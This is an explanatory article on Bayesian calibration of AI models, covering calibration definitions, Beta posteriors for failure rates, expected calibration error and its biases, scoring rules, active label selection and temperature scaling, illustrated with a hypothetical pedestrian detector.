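# Bayesian calibration of AI models: confidence estimates, failure rates and safety assurance

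## What calibrated confidence means and where Bayes' rule enters

Bayesian calibration of AI models uses Bayesian statistics to produce, correct and check the probabilities that machine-learning models attach to their outputs. Many models give a probability with each answer, such as 80% for "this email is spam". A model is calibrated if these probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers given a probability of 80% turn out to be true. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst describes whatever is unknown with a probability distribution and updates that distribution as data arrive. The same method helps estimate how often a model fails and how sure anyone can be of that rate after a limited number of tests, which matters a great deal for safety.

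The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting, according to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021). *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, it rains in the long run on 30% of the days for which he forecast a 30% chance.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose a hypothetical camera-based detector signals to a vehicle whether a person is ahead. Its developers test it on 100 held-out images (labelled images not used in training), and it gets 92 right, an accuracy of 92%. But the vehicle's software has to decide whether to brake based on one image at a time.

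The 92% accuracy is little help with that choice, because the eight errors could be anywhere. If the detector attaches 92% confidence to every answer, its confidence is correct on average but marks no answer as more doubtful than any other. Suppose instead that it attaches 99% to 80 answers, of which 79 are right, and 65% to the other 20, of which 13 are right. Accuracy is still 92%, but the vehicle can slow down for the 20 doubtful images, which contain seven of the eight errors. If the detector attached 99% to all 100 answers with the same accuracy, anyone who took its confidence at face value would expect one error and get eight. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note that high confidence in a wrong answer may go unquestioned, whereas a report of high uncertainty gives a human the chance to step in.

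### Calibration defined

Write X for the image, Y = 1 if a person is ahead and Y = 0 if not, and f(X) for the detector's probability that a person is there. The detector is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p that it outputs,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

where the upright bar means "given that". Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, use this definition and add that real predictors seldom meet it exactly; how to measure the gap is a problem of its own. The same line covers confidence in an answer, if Y = 1 stands for "the answer is right" and p for the confidence attached to it.

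The definition requires many cases. If the detector outputs 80% and the road turns out to be empty, nobody can conclude anything about its calibration from that one image. (Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% are the exception, since a single miss refutes them.)

The definition also conditions on the output, not on the image. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) explains that this puts all cases with the same predicted probability into one group, even if their true probabilities differ. Suppose a detector gives 100 images a 20% probability of showing a pedestrian, and 20 of them show a pedestrian in plain view while the other 80 show a plainly empty road. The detector is calibrated on this group, although a human would have been certain about every image in it. Two calibrated forecasters can likewise give 60% and 30% for rain on the same day without contradiction, as Gopalan and Hu point out, because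 each number is an average over a different set of days.

A forecaster can be calibrated and still be useless. If people appear in 10% of all images, a detector that outputs 10% for every image is perfectly calibrated, but its output contains no information about the road. *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) compares this "useless" forecaster with a "perfect" one who forecasts only 0% or 100% and is always right. Both are well calibrated, but they differ in refinement. Calibrated forecaster A is at least as refined as calibrated forecaster B if adding random noise to A's forecasts could reproduce the statistical pattern of B's. A user offered one of the two forecasts should then want A's, whatever decision the user has to make.

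A classifier can also have the highest possible accuracy and arbitrarily bad calibration, as *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) observes. A detector that outputs a 51% probability of a person whenever one is there and 49% whenever the road is empty classifies every case correctly, but its probabilities are badly off.

Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's probabilities to be useful. The two extreme detectors support this claim. A simple correction can turn one detector's 51% into 100% and its 49% into 0%, but no correction can extract any information from the other's constant 10%. Someone still has to make that correction before the vehicle relies on the number. Once a forecast is calibrated, a user can act on it directly. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella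 on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9, so the best policy is to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast can apply that threshold to the forecast as if it were the true probability.

A further limit, more important for safety, is that the guarantee holds only on average over the whole population of cases. Suppose the detector outputs 80% on 900 daytime images, of which 738 show a person, and on 100 night images, of which 62 do. Together that makes 800 in 1,000, which matches the 80% output, but the true share is 82% for the daytime images and 62% for the night images. Multicalibration is a stronger requirement that the confidence match the true share within each of many chosen groups.

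### Bayes' rule and its vocabulary

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E has come in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), applies Bayes' rule to a medical test. The test gives the right result 80% of the time for both infected and healthy people, and 0.1% of the population has the infection. After a positive result, the probability of infection is (0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.999), or about 0.4%. That is four times the rate in the population but still very low, because false positives far outnumber true positives.

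For an unknown quantity θ with many possible values, and data D, the rule has the same shape:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) × p(θ) / p(D)

The *prior*, p(θ), is the distribution over θ before observing the data D. The *likelihood*, p(D | θ), is the probability of D for each possible value of θ. Multiplying the two and dividing by p(D), so that the total probability is one, gives the *posterior*, p(θ | D), which is the distribution over θ after observing D. When more data arrive, this posterior becomes the prior for the next update.

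A *credible interval* is a range that contains the unknown value θ with a stated posterior probability, such as 95%. It is easy to confuse with the confidence interval of classical statistics. As Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain in *Position*, the "95%" in a 95% confidence interval describes the procedure, which would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples.

Often the aim is to predict a new outcome y for a new input x, and θ is only a means to that end. The *posterior predictive distribution* averages the predictions of all parameter values, each weighted by its posterior probability:

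p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

An analyst who picked the single best-fitting θ and predicted from that alone would be ignoring every other value that the data still allow.

### An error rate from 100 images

Let θ be the detector's error rate, the probability that it gives a wrong answer on a fresh image of the same kind as those in its test. The Beta distribution is a standard prior for such a rate. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1) and a mean of a/(a+b). With a = b = 1 it is flat, so every error rate from 0 to 1 starts out equally plausible.

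If the images are independent of one another, the likelihood of 8 errors and 92 right answers is proportional to θ^8 × (1−θ)^92. Multiplying by a flat prior leaves this form unchanged, so the posterior is a Beta density with a = 9 and b = 93. Its mean is 9/102, or 8.8%, and its central 95% credible interval runs from about 4% to 15%. In general, the analyst updates a Beta prior by adding the number of errors to a and the number of right answers to b.

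The mean is also the posterior predictive probability that the next answer will be wrong. For a uniform prior, Dawid gives the forecast for the next trial after r events in n trials as (r+1)/(n+2). The forecast here is slightly above the raw 8% because the uniform prior has the same effect as two extra images, one wrong and one right. With no errors in 100 images, the formula would give 1/102 rather than zero, which is reasonable because 100 successes cannot rule out a failure on the next image.

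A stronger prior has more influence on the estimate. Suppose the developers had seen 2% errors in an earlier version of the detector and chose Beta(2, 98), which has the weight of 100 images. The same test would then give Beta(10, 190), with a mean of 5%. Whether that is a better estimate than 8.8% depends on whether the earlier version is a fair guide to this one. In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an informative but weak prior to forecast how AI systems would do on new benchmarks. They set the prior mean from public results of earlier evaluations but kept its total weight at two, so that the few observed outcomes (at most 31) could quickly override it. Their squared-error score was 24.6% lower than that of a constant forecast of 0.5, which is an easy baseline to beat, but the method needs almost no computation.

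### Three places to apply the rule

The Beta(9, 93) posterior treats the detector as a black box and estimates only its overall failure rate. The estimate is 8.8% for both a sunlit crossing and a foggy lane, so it doesn't indicate which answers the vehicle should doubt.

Bayes' rule can also apply to the *model's weights*, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Ordinary training produces one set of weights. In a Bayesian neural network, the whole set is the unknown θ, the training images and labels are the data, and the posterior covers many sets of weights that fit those data. The prediction for a new image is the posterior predictive average. Suppose only two sets of weights remain plausible, with posterior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and they give a 95% and a 40% chance that an image contains a person. The average is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40, or 78.5%. Real networks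 can have millions of weights, and Gillis and Trappenberg note that the exact posterior cannot be computed for all but the simplest networks, so practitioners approximate it.

Developers can instead leave the trained network unchanged and apply Bayes' rule to a *correction fitted to its outputs*. The idea of a correction is old. Dawid cites the suggestion, already common at the time, that if it rains on only 20% of the days with a 30% forecast, users should read "30%" as 20%. The Bayesian version puts a prior on the correction and updates it with held-out labels. In the crudest form of this, developers do a separate Beta update for each output level. If the detector output about 90% on 40 held-out images and 30 of them showed a person, a uniform prior gives a Beta(31, 11) posterior, and the vehicle should treat "90%" as the posterior mean, roughly 74%.

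People call all three "Bayesian", but success at one does not carry over to the others. A good posterior over the weights does not measure how often the detector fails on real roads, and a narrow credible interval for the failure rate does not correct the confidence on each image. Applying Bayes' rule does not by itself make a probability calibrated either. A posterior depends on the analyst's assumptions, whereas calibration is, in Valdenegro-Toro's words, "fundamentally a frequentist measure" and must be checked against outcomes.

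In engineering and the physical sciences, "Bayesian calibration" has another established meaning, which is fitting the unknown parameters of a physical simulator to measurements. The standard reference is *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O'Hagan, 2001), which illustrates the method with data from a nuclear radiation release at Tomsk. It models each measurement as the simulator's output at the best-fitting parameter values, multiplied by a scale factor, plus a discrepancy term for the simulator's error, plus measurement noise. The method is still in active use. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) applies a descendant of it to the heat tolerance of mirrors for chip-making machines. The paper also describes the method's main weakness. Unless the analyst constrains the discrepancy term, it can compensate for wrong parameter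 values, so the measurements alone cannot determine which values are right. Both fields use priors and posteriors, but simulator calibration estimates physical parameters and does not address whether stated probabilities match frequencies.

### Noise in the data and gaps in knowledge

A forecast of 78.5% can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the data that more data of the same kind would not remove. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler, where each new reading is as noisy as the last. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model or parameters, and more data can reduce it. A classifier trained on 100 dogs and one cat will do badly on cats until it trains on more pictures of them. For the detector, sensor noise in a dark image causes aleatoric uncertainty, while a shortage of wheelchair users in the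 training images causes epistemic uncertainty.

The earlier Bayesian network shows that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can produce the same forecast. Its plausible sets of weights gave 95% and 40%, and this disagreement is epistemic because more training images could show which set is right. If both sets had given 78.5%, the average would have been the same, but the uncertainty would have been aleatoric as far as that model is concerned. The epistemic case calls for more training images and the aleatoric case perhaps for a better sensor, but the forecast alone does not show which case applies.

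The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise call the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can be either kind depending on the model and its features. For example, a thermal camera might detect a pedestrian whom an ordinary camera loses in the dark, which would show that what had counted as noise was due to a missing measurement.

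The phrase "more data" is also ambiguous. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues against the common practice of using "epistemic" and "reducible" as synonyms. It describes a case in which no amount of data from the conditions of use would remove the uncertainty, but one sample from elsewhere would. It proposes a separate category for ignorance that can be reduced only by changing where the data come from. The detector's developers could face a similar problem if their test vehicles drive only by day. Another million images from the same vehicles may teach them almost nothing about night conditions, and a modest number of night drives would teach them more.

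## Measuring whether a model's confidence is right

To check calibration, developers run the finished model on held-out cases and compare its confidence with how often it was right. An exact value such as 93.4% may occur only once in a test, so they sort the predictions into *bins* of similar confidence. They then plot each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence in a *reliability diagram*. A calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

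The hypothetical pedestrian detector chooses between two answers, so its confidence in the chosen one is never below 50%. Suppose its developers test it on 100 difficult images and get the following results.

| Confidence | Images | Mean confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 10 | 55% | 6 | 60% | +5 points |
| 60–70% | 10 | 65% | 6 | 60% | −5 points |
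| 70–80% | 20 | 75% | 15 | 75% | 0 |
| 80–90% | 20 | 85% | 16 | 80% | −5 points |
| 90–100% | 40 | 93% | 34 | 85% | −8 points |

### Expected calibration error and its faults

The most common summary of such a table is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

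n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. For the detector this gives 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.2 percentage points. The *maximum calibration error* is the largest single gap, which is 8 points here.

The result depends on where the developers draw the bins. If they merge the two lowest ones, the new bin has 20 images, a mean confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 60%. Its gap is zero, and ECE falls to 4.2 points, although the detector has not changed. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) explains that opposite errors within a bin can cancel. The choice of bins matters even more when a model uses only a few confidence values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested the language model GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and found that its ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20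 bins. Most of the model's stated confidences were round numbers such as 95 and 100, so moving a bin's edge slightly could shift many answers into a different bin.

Narrower bins reduce this cancelling, but each then holds fewer cases, so chance alone creates gaps. With 100 images, a perfectly calibrated detector whose confidences fell into the same five bins would still have an expected ECE of about 6.6 points, because every chance deviation counts as a positive gap. The detector scored only 5.2 points, so its ECE is not evidence that it is miscalibrated. With 100 times as many images, the contribution from chance would fall to about 0.7 points.

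Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating models whose true calibration error they knew. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. In one simulation, detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 samples, and with fewer than 500 samples only errors above 10% could be detected reliably. The bias can also distort comparisons between models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that more accurate models could look either better or worse calibrated than less accurate ones, depending on the number of bins. The bias varies between models because chance deviations are larger when accuracy is closer to 50%.

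Since too few bins tend to lower the measured error and too few cases per bin tend to raise it, a binned ECE can be off in either direction. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive a limit on the total bias. For B bins of equal width and n test cases, the average bias is at most

(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / n)

where L limits how steeply the true frequency can change with the model's output. The first term comes from binning and shrinks with more bins, while the second comes from chance and grows with them. The best number of bins therefore grows only as the cube root of n, and halving the bound takes eight times as many labels.

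For estimating ECE, Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of cases over bins of equal width, since confident models put most of their predictions into the top one or two equal-width bins. They also propose adding bins only as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. For ten image classifiers, they used each estimator to choose among three correction methods. The choice based on the standard ECE agreed with their best estimate of the right choice in three cases, and the choice based on the new estimator agreed in seven. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) uses squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. It multiplies the errors of different predictions in the same bin so that independent noise averages out, whereas squaring the bin's average error would count the noise as error. It then puts a confidence interval around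 the result.

None of this detects errors that cancel between subgroups at the same confidence level. The previous section's 80% outputs were too low by day and too high by night but matched the overall frequency, so they add nothing to ECE, however finely the confidence scale is divided. To detect these errors, developers have to calculate the gaps separately for day and night.

### Proper scoring rules

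A *scoring rule* gives a forecast a number once the outcome is known, with lower numbers better in the convention used here. It is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

If the true probability is q, the expected score for one case is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the forecast p, so the expected score is lowest when p = q. ECE lacks this property, since always reporting the base rate can also give a perfect ECE.

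The same algebra splits the Brier score of a whole test. Write c for the true frequency of the event among all cases with the same forecast p. The average score is then

mean of (p − c)² + mean of c(1 − c)

The first term is the calibration error. The second is small if the model sorts cases into groups whose outcomes are nearly certain. For a calibrated model, c equals p, so the second term measures *sharpness*, which is how close the forecasts are to 0% or 100%. Weather forecasters split the second term into the uncertainty of the base rate minus the model's "resolution", which is how much the observed frequency varies across forecasts.

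Two detectors from the previous section show why the split is worth reporting. The first always outputs the 10% base rate, so it has no calibration error and a second term of 0.1 × 0.9, which gives a Brier score of 0.09. The other outputs 51% for every person and 49% for every empty road, so it has a calibration error of 0.49² and a second term of zero, which gives a Brier score of about 0.24. The first detector has the better total score even though it is useless, but the split shows that the other detector's whole score is calibration error, which can be corrected.

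The *log score* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. It differs from the Brier score mainly by penalizing confident mistakes more heavily. Suppose a person is ahead and the detector outputs a 1% chance of that. Its squared error is 0.98 and its log score is 4.6. If it outputs 0.01%, the squared error rises only to 0.9998, but the log score doubles to 9.2, and at exactly 0% the log score is infinite. Developers who are most worried about confident misses may therefore prefer the log score, though a few mislabelled images can then dominate the result.

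Proper scores can also measure calibration error without bins. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) fit a correction to the model's outputs on part of the held-out data and calculate how much it improves the score on the rest. If the best possible correction brings no improvement, the model is calibrated. They adapt the score so that the improvement estimates the same average absolute gap as ECE. A correction fitted to limited data can't beat the ideal one on average, so the average estimate does not exceed the true error. A high estimate is therefore good evidence that a model is miscalibrated, but a low one is weaker evidence that it is calibrated, since the fitted correction may have been poor. In tests on outputs modelled on real classifiers, where the true error was known, the method was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for two-class problems and the most accurate of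 five for problems with more classes.

### Coverage for numerical predictions

If the detector also estimates the distance to the person, it can give a range, such as "between 18 and 24 metres, with 90% probability". Developers can check such ranges by measuring *interval coverage*, the share of true values that fall inside their predicted ranges. If 164 of 200 measured distances fall inside their 90% ranges, coverage is 82%. Under a uniform prior, the 95% credible interval for coverage runs from about 76% to 87%, which is entirely below 90%, so the ranges are too narrow.

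Coverage has some of the same weaknesses as calibration. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) explain in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that coverage is an average over all inputs. Ranges can therefore be too wide for nearby pedestrians and too narrow for distant ones, yet still contain the truth 90% of the time overall. A model's coverage can also be correct for its 90% ranges but wrong for its 50% ranges. Very wide ranges can achieve high coverage, so developers should also report the typical width.

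To check every level at once, developers can record where each true value falls within its predicted distribution, for example at the 30th percentile. If the predictions are calibrated, these percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100, and their histogram is flat apart from chance variation. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, calculates how many bins the histogram can have. With N equal bins, n test cases and a departure from flatness of size ε, the signal strength is roughly nε²/√(2N), so adding bins reduces the power to detect a given departure. In his example, 5,000 percentiles come from a distribution that ripples 50 times between 0 and 100, with ε about 0.127. With few bins, the ripples average out and the model looks calibrated. To keep the combined probability of a false alarm and a miss at 10%, a tester can use at most 303 bins.

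### How much one bin can tell

The largest gap is in the top row of the detector's table, where the mean confidence was 93% but only 34 of 40 predictions were right. Under a uniform prior, the posterior for the accuracy in this bin is Beta(35, 7). Its mean is 35/42, or 83.3%, and its central 95% credible interval runs from 70.8% to 92.8%. The stated 93% lies just above this interval, and the posterior probability that the true accuracy is 93% or higher is about 2%.

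This result is only weak evidence of overconfidence. A detector that was correct 93% of the time would get 34 or fewer out of 40 right in about 6% of tests. The developers also looked at five bins and picked the worst. If each bin had the same 6% chance of such a result, a perfectly calibrated detector would show at least one in about a quarter of tests.

The result also depends on the prior. *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers* (Ji, Logan and colleagues, 2020) uses a weak prior centred on the model's own confidence, which here would be Beta(1.86, 0.14). This prior has the same total weight as the uniform prior, two cases, but it raises the posterior mean to 85.4%, the upper end of the interval to about 94%, and the probability that accuracy is at least 93% to about 6%. The interval now includes the stated confidence of 93%, which it did not under the uniform prior. Since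 both priors are reasonable, the sensible conclusion is that the detector is probably overconfident and needs more testing. With 340 right out of 400, the interval under the uniform prior would be about 81% to 88%, and the choice between these priors would hardly affect the result.

Ji and colleagues extend this calculation to ECE. They give each bin its own Beta posterior, draw one accuracy at random from each, calculate the resulting ECE, and repeat. The distribution of the results is a posterior for ECE. They applied this method to five image and text classifiers. With 100 labelled cases, the credible intervals were too wide to show whether any of the five was miscalibrated. With 1,000, the classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, was clearly overconfident wherever its confidence exceeded 30%. The full test sets, of 7,500 to 70,000 cases, showed overconfidence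 in all five.

At small sample sizes, their estimates were also closer to the full-test ECE than those from the ordinary calculation. Part of that advantage comes from the prior, which assumes the model is roughly calibrated and so pulls the noisy gaps towards zero. The full-test ECE is itself a binned estimate, so the comparison doesn't show how close either method came to the true calibration error. A posterior for ECE also has no values below zero, so its mean will be positive even for a perfectly calibrated model.

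### Choosing which cases to label

Labels are often the expensive part of a test. A posterior for each group of cases shows where knowledge is thinnest, and Ji and colleagues use it to decide which case a human should label next. They call this *active assessment*. The groups can be confidence bins or the classes that the model predicts, and the procedure repeats four steps:

1. Draw one possible accuracy for each group from its current posterior.
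2. Use these draws to pick the group where a label promises the most for the task. To find the least accurate class, that is the one with the lowest draw. To estimate all accuracies well, it is the one where a label should most reduce the posterior variance, weighted by the group's size.
3. Label a random case from that group.
4. Update the group's posterior.

This method is called Thompson sampling. Because the draws are random, a group with few labels and a wide posterior sometimes gets an extreme value and so receives more labels. This prevents the procedure from settling too early on a group that only looks bad by chance.

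Active assessment reduced the number of labels needed most when the goal was to find a model's least accurate class. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, random sampling with a uniform prior needed labels for 96.9% of the 50,000 test images to identify that class reliably, while active assessment needed 9.3%. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 81.1% and 24.9%. On DBpedia, an easy text dataset, active assessment needed 11.6%, slightly more than the 8.0% for random sampling.

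For estimating ECE the results were mixed. The following figures are the average percentage errors, relative to the full-test ECE, after 100 labels.

| Dataset | Random, uniform prior | Random, informative prior | Active, informative prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.0 | 40.8 | 22.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 108.2 | 80.6 | 36.6 |
| DBpedia | 169.1 | 125.9 | 60.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.7 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
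| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 24.7 | 22.3 | 28.7 |

On the last two datasets, active selection did worse than the informative prior alone, and on 20 Newsgroups it did worse than the simplest method. One likely reason is that the procedure chose labels to improve the estimates of each bin's accuracy, not of ECE itself. The informative prior beat the uniform prior in every row and needs no extra labels, so it is the safer part of the method to adopt. Even the lowest error in the table is about 20%.

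Later work has mostly used the idea to estimate a model's overall performance. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, train a second model to predict the tested model's errors on unlabelled cases, and choose which cases to label to improve those predictions. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduce the computation this requires by showing that the second model can be smaller than the language model under test and needs no retraining as labels arrive. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends active testing to tasks where the model writes free text, with an estimator that is unbiased in theory.

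Two other methods keep an explicit posterior. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) deals with models that answer the same prompt differently each time, and for each new query it chooses the prompt whose outcome is least certain. *BayesAME* (2026) selects benchmark questions by how much information they are expected to add, and stops when the remaining uncertainty falls below a threshold set by the user.

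### What an assessor should ask to see

An ECE of 2% means little unless the assessor knows how many cases it was calculated from. An assessor should ask for the reliability diagram, with the count and a credible interval for every bin, and for the rule used to set the bins, which the developers should have fixed before they looked at the results. The ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get on a test of the same size is also a useful comparison, and developers can simulate it in minutes. If they selected cases for labelling actively, or deliberately oversampled some kinds, the overall figure must weight each group by its share in real use, not its share of the labels.

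The source of the labels also needs checking. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) audited a model that reads police crash reports and gives probabilities for facts such as whether a driver fell asleep. They compared its outputs with the official coded fields and with 2,416 judgments of the same texts by people who had not seen the model's answers. The coded fields often omit facts that the officer wrote down, and comparing the model with them understated how accurately it had read the reports. In a calibration test, these omissions would make a well-calibrated model look overconfident about the events it detects.

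The assessor should then ask for the same diagram for each subgroup that matters, such as night images or wheelchair users. Small subgroups can still be informative if the error is large. Of the previous section's 100 night images, 62 showed a person, which gives a 95% credible interval of about 52% to 71%, well below the detector's 80% confidence. In a subgroup of only ten images, almost any error could go undetected, and the test report should state this.

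Finally, the test needs enough cases near the probabilities at which the decision changes. Suppose the vehicle brakes whenever the chance of a person is at least 2%. The developers then mainly need to know whether a person is present in 1% of the cases where the model outputs 1%, and a bin from 0% to 10% is far too wide to show that. If they collect 300 images with outputs near 1% and three of them show a person, the frequency matches the output, but the 95% credible interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.9%, which includes the braking threshold. If 30 of 3,000 images show a person, the interval narrows to between 0.7% and 1.4%. The model's output must also be fine enough for the decision. Rafe and Das found that their model rounded its probabilities to two decimals, and that its lowest possible output was higher than the true frequency of several rare events. Its raw outputs therefore could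 not be calibrated for those events, however well it ranked the reports.

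## Correcting a trained model's confidence with held-out labels

If a test shows that a model is miscalibrated, developers can often correct its confidence without retraining it. They collect a *calibration set* of labelled cases that the model did not train on, compare its outputs with the labels, and fit a function that turns each output into a better-calibrated probability. They need a separate test set to check the result, because a correction nearly always looks good on the labels used to fit it.

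### Temperature scaling

A classifier computes a raw score z_k, or *logit*, for each class k and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by one positive number T, the temperature, before this conversion:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The hypothetical pedestrian detector has only two classes, so its confidence depends only on the gap between the two scores and equals 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/T)). Suppose "person" scores 4 higher than "empty road". At T = 1, which leaves the model unchanged, the confidence is 0.982. A temperature of 2 halves the gap and lowers the confidence to 0.881. Dividing all scores by the same positive number can't change which one is largest, so the detector's answer and accuracy stay the same.

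To fit the temperature, developers choose the T that gives the lowest average log score on the calibration set. Suppose the gap is 4 on all 100 calibration images and the detector gets 88 of them right. The best temperature is then almost exactly 2, because dividing the gap by 2 gives a confidence of 88.1%, which is close to the accuracy. Real gaps vary, so one temperature is a compromise between them. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that the problem is convex in 1/T and has a single best solution as long as the model gets at least one calibration case wrong. A simple search finds it in a fraction of a second.

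The idea behind temperature scaling has been traced to the statistician David Cox, who used a similar scaling parameter in 1958 to test whether forecasts were calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues popularized it in machine learning with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). In their best-known result, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. They also tried *matrix scaling*, which lets every class score affect every other and needs 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. Fitted on 5,000 labels, it raised the ECE to 25.49%. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE in 18 of their 19 tests, and the exception was a model whose ECE was already below 1%.

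### What later work found

Temperature scaling is still a common default, but other corrections now do better on many models. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset, and ranked them by how much they improved the Brier score. For two-class models, the three best on average were quadratic scaling, Platt scaling and beta calibration, which all fit a smooth curve with two or three parameters. Platt scaling, for example, multiplies the gap between the two class scores by one number and adds another. Temperature scaling doesn't add a number, so it always leaves an output of 50% at 50% and can't correct a detector that overestimates the chance of a person on every image. The added number can help with this, but it may also change some answers near 50%.

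Quadratic scaling adds a squared term. An earlier paper, *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025), gives a simple justification for it. Suppose the score gaps follow one bell curve when a person is present and another when the road is empty. The logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic, so by Bayes' rule the correct log-odds are a quadratic function of the gap. The squared terms cancel only if the two curves are equally wide, and then Platt scaling is enough.

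The same paper makes matrix scaling usable by penalizing large parameters, with a penalty that weakens as the number of labels grows. This version came first on average in the CalArena tests with several classes, while ordinary matrix scaling barely improved on temperature scaling. The penalty acts as a prior. For example, a squared penalty gives the same estimate as the peak of the posterior under a normal prior centred on zero.

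How much a correction helps depends on the model. For the image classifiers in CalArena, the uncorrected model beat fewer than 20% of the corrected versions. For older tabular-data models on two-class problems, it beat about half of them, and several corrections made the predictions worse.

Temperature scaling also has trouble with some kinds of output. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tested five models that predict which customers will leave a telephone company. Some were tree ensembles trained with extra weight on the rarer class, which gave their outputs two separate peaks, and temperature scaling failed to correct those outputs. *Isotonic regression*, which fits a step function that never decreases, was the best calibration method for four of the five models. It can follow almost any rising curve, but *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods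 for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) warns that its results vary more when the calibration set is small.

### A posterior over the temperature

A fitted temperature is an estimate, and its uncertainty depends on the number of labels. If the developers in the earlier example had just 25 images with a gap of 4, and the detector got 22 right, the best temperature would still be about 2. But under a uniform prior, the 95% credible interval for the accuracy would run from 70% to 96%, which corresponds to temperatures between about 1.3 and 4.8. With 2,200 right out of 2,500, the temperature range would be 1.9 to 2.1.

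The Bayesian version of temperature scaling keeps the whole range:

1. Choose a prior over T.
2. For each possible T, multiply together the probabilities that the corrected model gives to the true labels. The product is the likelihood of that T.
3. Combine the two by Bayes' rule to get the posterior over T.
4. For a new image, calculate the confidence at each T and average the results, weighted by the posterior.

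Suppose the posterior puts equal weight on temperatures of 1.5, 2 and 3. For a gap of 4, these give confidences of 0.935, 0.881 and 0.791, which average 0.869. This is slightly below the 0.881 from T = 2 alone, because going from 2 to 3 lowers the confidence more than going from 2 to 1.5 raises it.

A difference of 1.2 percentage points will seldom change a decision, but the relative effect is larger for extreme outputs. Suppose "empty road" scores 8 higher than "person". The chance of a person is 1.8% at T = 2, but the three temperatures give 0.5%, 1.8% and 6.5%, which average 2.9%. A vehicle that brakes whenever the chance of a person is at least 2% would brake if it used the average but not if it used the point estimate.

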